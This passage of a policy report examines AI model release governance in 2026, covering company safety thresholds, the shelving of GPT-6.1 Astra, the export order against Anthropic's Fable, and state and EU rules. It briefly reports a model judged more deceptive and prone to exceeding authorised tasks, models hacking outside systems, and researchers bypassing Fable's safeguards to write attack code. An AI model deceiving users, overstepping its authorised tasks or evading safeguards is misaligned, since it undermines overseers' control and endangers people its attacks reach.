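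Some of the problems that the Partnership on AI foresaw have since become familiar. A laboratory might delay its work to build protections, only for a competitor to launch a similar system without them. A company might call a restrictive policy responsible publication when its real aim was to protect intellectual property. Talented young researchers might avoid employers that review risky work, because publishing freely is better for their careers.

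Conferences have adopted a mild version of the recommendations. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to write a statement of broader impact in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the next year. The checklist asks about possible harms and about safeguards on released models or datasets that people could easily misuse. Authors who leave out the checklist risk having their paper rejected without review, but answering "no" to a question is not in itself a reason for rejection. Reviewers can refer a worrying paper to separate ethics reviewers. ICML, a similar conference, asks for a short impact statement.

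Peer review doesn't control disclosure very well, because AI researchers often post a paper online before the reviewers have read it. If the paper is then rejected, the authors lose some prestige, but the information is already public. The employer makes the decision that matters before the paper is posted, through arrangements such as DeepMind's embargo or Anthropic's internal review.

### How a threshold holds up a model

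The leading companies have written safety frameworks for finished models. A framework lists some dangerous abilities, sets a level for each, and specifies the safeguards the company must have before a model at that level can move to the next stage. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

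OpenAI rated GPT‑5.6 Sol below Critical for cybersecurity in June 2026 because the model did not put together a complete working attack by itself, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The model did find bugs in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, along with some of the building blocks of an attack. OpenAI acknowledged that such a threshold can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

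In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, the model behind the ten mathematics proofs, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI also paused some other model work. It had not shown that Astra had reached that level, but under this approach doubt is enough reason to hold a model back.

OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, but still released it with restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes a broad release in which only trusted testers would at first get the strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI warned other customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. The threshold therefore delayed and restricted Astra's release but did not prevent it.

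On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

So OpenAI held back the first Astra because of its capabilities and the second because of its behavior. A company can reserve a hacking ability for vetted security teams, but vetting users does little about a model that might deceive them. OpenAI instead released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company's own staff from using the model, and according to the internal-public gap argument, much of the danger lies in that internal use.

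A company can change the framework that binds it. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its own, most of which dated to 2023, when many of the risks were still theoretical. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This rule relies on the marginal-risk argument and has the same weakness.

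### Competitors, investors and staff

In 2026, the people applying these thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic also had to think about their companies' plans to sell shares to the public for the first time, in what could be record offerings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

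A share sale can push a company to release sooner, to show fast growth, or to hold back, because a serious accident just before or after the sale would be very expensive. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay relieves only some of the pressure on release dates, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

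Anthropic also faced pressure from customers, who had complained about refusals. When OpenAI announced its restrictions on Astra, Anthropic launched new versions of Fable and Mythos with fewer interruptions. It said that its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and about 60% less often on cybersecurity for some users. It also introduced a way to monitor business customers without keeping their data, which it had originally insisted on storing. Fewer interventions could mean weaker protection or more accurate classifiers, and determining which would require knowing how many dangerous requests the new safeguards miss.

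Staff can press for caution, mainly by threatening to leave. OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and other senior safety staff by the time it paused work in August. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that the pause was a genuine effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and that more researchers would have left without it. But staff don't always get their way. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

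None of these reports shows that money or a rival changed a particular decision. OpenAI slowed Astra while Anthropic was saying that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so competition didn't determine that decision. Freedman expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking alignment to determine how long such caution would last.

### The order against Claude Fable

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could use the framework to find out whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency would decide based on classified tests of hacking ability. They could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before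 the limited-access stage, when other trusted partners would receive it, and could choose those partners together with officials. The order stated that nothing in its section on the framework authorised mandatory licensing of the development, publication or release of models.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power. It ordered Anthropic to stop all access by foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own employees, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had launched three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

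Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis. The department sent an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department relied on a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

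Both uses were new. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. The department also applied a rule about particular countries to every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

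The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With their technique, Fable identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the technique added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But a senior administration official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic's response to the problem.

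On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and to let its own foreign staff use it. On 30 June the department withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and staff to help test them.

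Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law, have clear rules and rely on technical evidence. The Fable order fell well short of that. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no review was required. The defenders in Glasswing, whom the government presumably wanted to protect, lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

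### The request about GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science and technology, asked but did not order OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. In a memo on 25 June, quoted by The Information, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

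The preview began the next day with around 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the names and the government gave feedback on them. The company said this arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. It agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release.

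Government testers examined the model over the following days, with OpenAI's technical staff on hand in Washington. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

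That appears to be legally correct, since the executive order ruled out compulsory clearance. But OpenAI got the request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department took a competitor's best models off the market. A company in that position could hardly treat the request as optional, and Altman's memo doesn't suggest that OpenAI did. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who has since joined OpenAI, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that a company refused clearance has no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal. David Sacks objected on different grounds, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access to the best American models would endanger the country's position in the AI race.

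Neither company was delayed much. In August both still faced a voluntary federal review whose details the government had not made public.

### Which stage each rule reaches

Legislators have mostly left the decision to release with the developer and required the developer to provide information about it. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that such rules may widen the gap between what a company has internally and what it has released, because the company can delay its duties by delaying the release. Whether they do depends on which event triggers each duty.

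| Rule | What triggers it | Internal deployment | Published methods | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Some duties apply all the time, others when an outsider gets the model | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Mostly, putting a model on the EU market | Largely exempt | No limit on publishing | Covered for the most capable models |
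| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The whole life of a model intended for the market | Partly covered | Not covered | Covered for the most capable models |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Training and deployment | Covered | Not covered | No separate rule |

SB 53 is the clearest example of a law whose duties don't all depend on a model's release. Its public transparency report is due when a developer makes a new model available to anyone outside the company, including a small group of partners. But a large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, and must protect the weights of unreleased ones. It must also send the state regular summaries about internal use, whether or not it releases the model.

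Anthropic's staff used its Model 2 heavily, though the company had no plan to release it. Under SB 53, Anthropic need not publish a transparency report on the model as long as no outsider uses it. But the summaries it sends to the state must include any assessment of catastrophic risk from the model's internal use. The state can therefore learn something about the model, while the public learns only what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

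SB 53 also gives company thresholds some legal force. A large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million. It may change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fine is trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion, so bad publicity is probably the stronger penalty.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely, but developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its definition of deployment included the developer's own use. The final version dropped that ban.

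Most duties under the EU AI Act begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before then. An explanatory passage also exempts models that a developer uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code behind a commercial service might not meet that condition. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold for "systemic risk", which may be well before release.

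The code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, fills part of the gap. Companies that sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But because the code is based on the Act, it does little to control models that developers never intend to put on the market.

As written, the White House accord of 29 September covers internal work more directly than the EU Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. In December Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the month to form the teams and hire the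 auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty and sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. The outside auditor could still make a difference, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, but that depends on how much it is allowed to see and publish.

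No rule in the table stops a developer from publishing a training method. The closest one, in the EU Act, requires more disclosure. Developers must keep technical documentation, including their training techniques, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. If the invented laboratory sold its new model in Europe, the office could learn how the laboratory had halved its costs, but rival laboratories could not.

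Publishing the method would still affect which models the rules cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model that once needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 0.75 × 10²⁶ with the new method, so its developer could build the same abilities without falling under the law. The model would still exceed the EU's usual threshold of 10²⁵. Controlling ideas directly has a precedent in the United States, which treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The Partnership on AI notes that critics have questioned whether that policy is constitutional. A similar policy for AI would also have to cover work like Muon.

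These laws can cover models with open weights, but whether they do depends largely on the compute thresholds. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. The EU Act exempts many open models from some of its paperwork, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk. The export rules that the Commerce Department used against Fable generally don't apply to technology that anyone can freely obtain. So the government could order Anthropic to cut off a model that was still on the company's computers, but would have had a much weaker case against a developer that had already posted its weights.

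Of the rules in the table, only the EU Act lets officials take a model off the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but such an order cannot remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.
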